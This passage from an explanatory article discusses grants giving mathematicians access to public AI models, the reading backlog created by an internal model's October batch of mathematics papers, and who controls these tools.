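These grants do not provide the internal model that produced the October batch, but the public models already help a great deal with reading the papers. Moshkovitz used one to work through the Unique Games proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had access only to the public version of Claude while they reworked an internal model's algorithm. The internal model might produce shorter proofs or explain unusual steps better.

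Wider access could also make the backlog worse. If each of the 50,000 grants led to one new paper a year, mathematicians would have almost 70 times as many papers to read as OpenAI released in October. Unlike with OpenAI's papers, a person would have chosen each problem and might be able to explain the proof. AGMAI asks for that, but a researcher can still prompt a model and post the result without understanding it.

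Readable papers and paid time for specialists would therefore probably do more to help mathematicians absorb the October results than access to the internal model. Access matters more for deciding which problems to work on next and who solves them. Even if access is free, a company still controls the model, its price and how long it remains available. Caltech (2026) and the American Institute of Mathematics are working with mathematicians to build a platform for organising and synthesising their work, which could give the profession more control over at least some of its tools.
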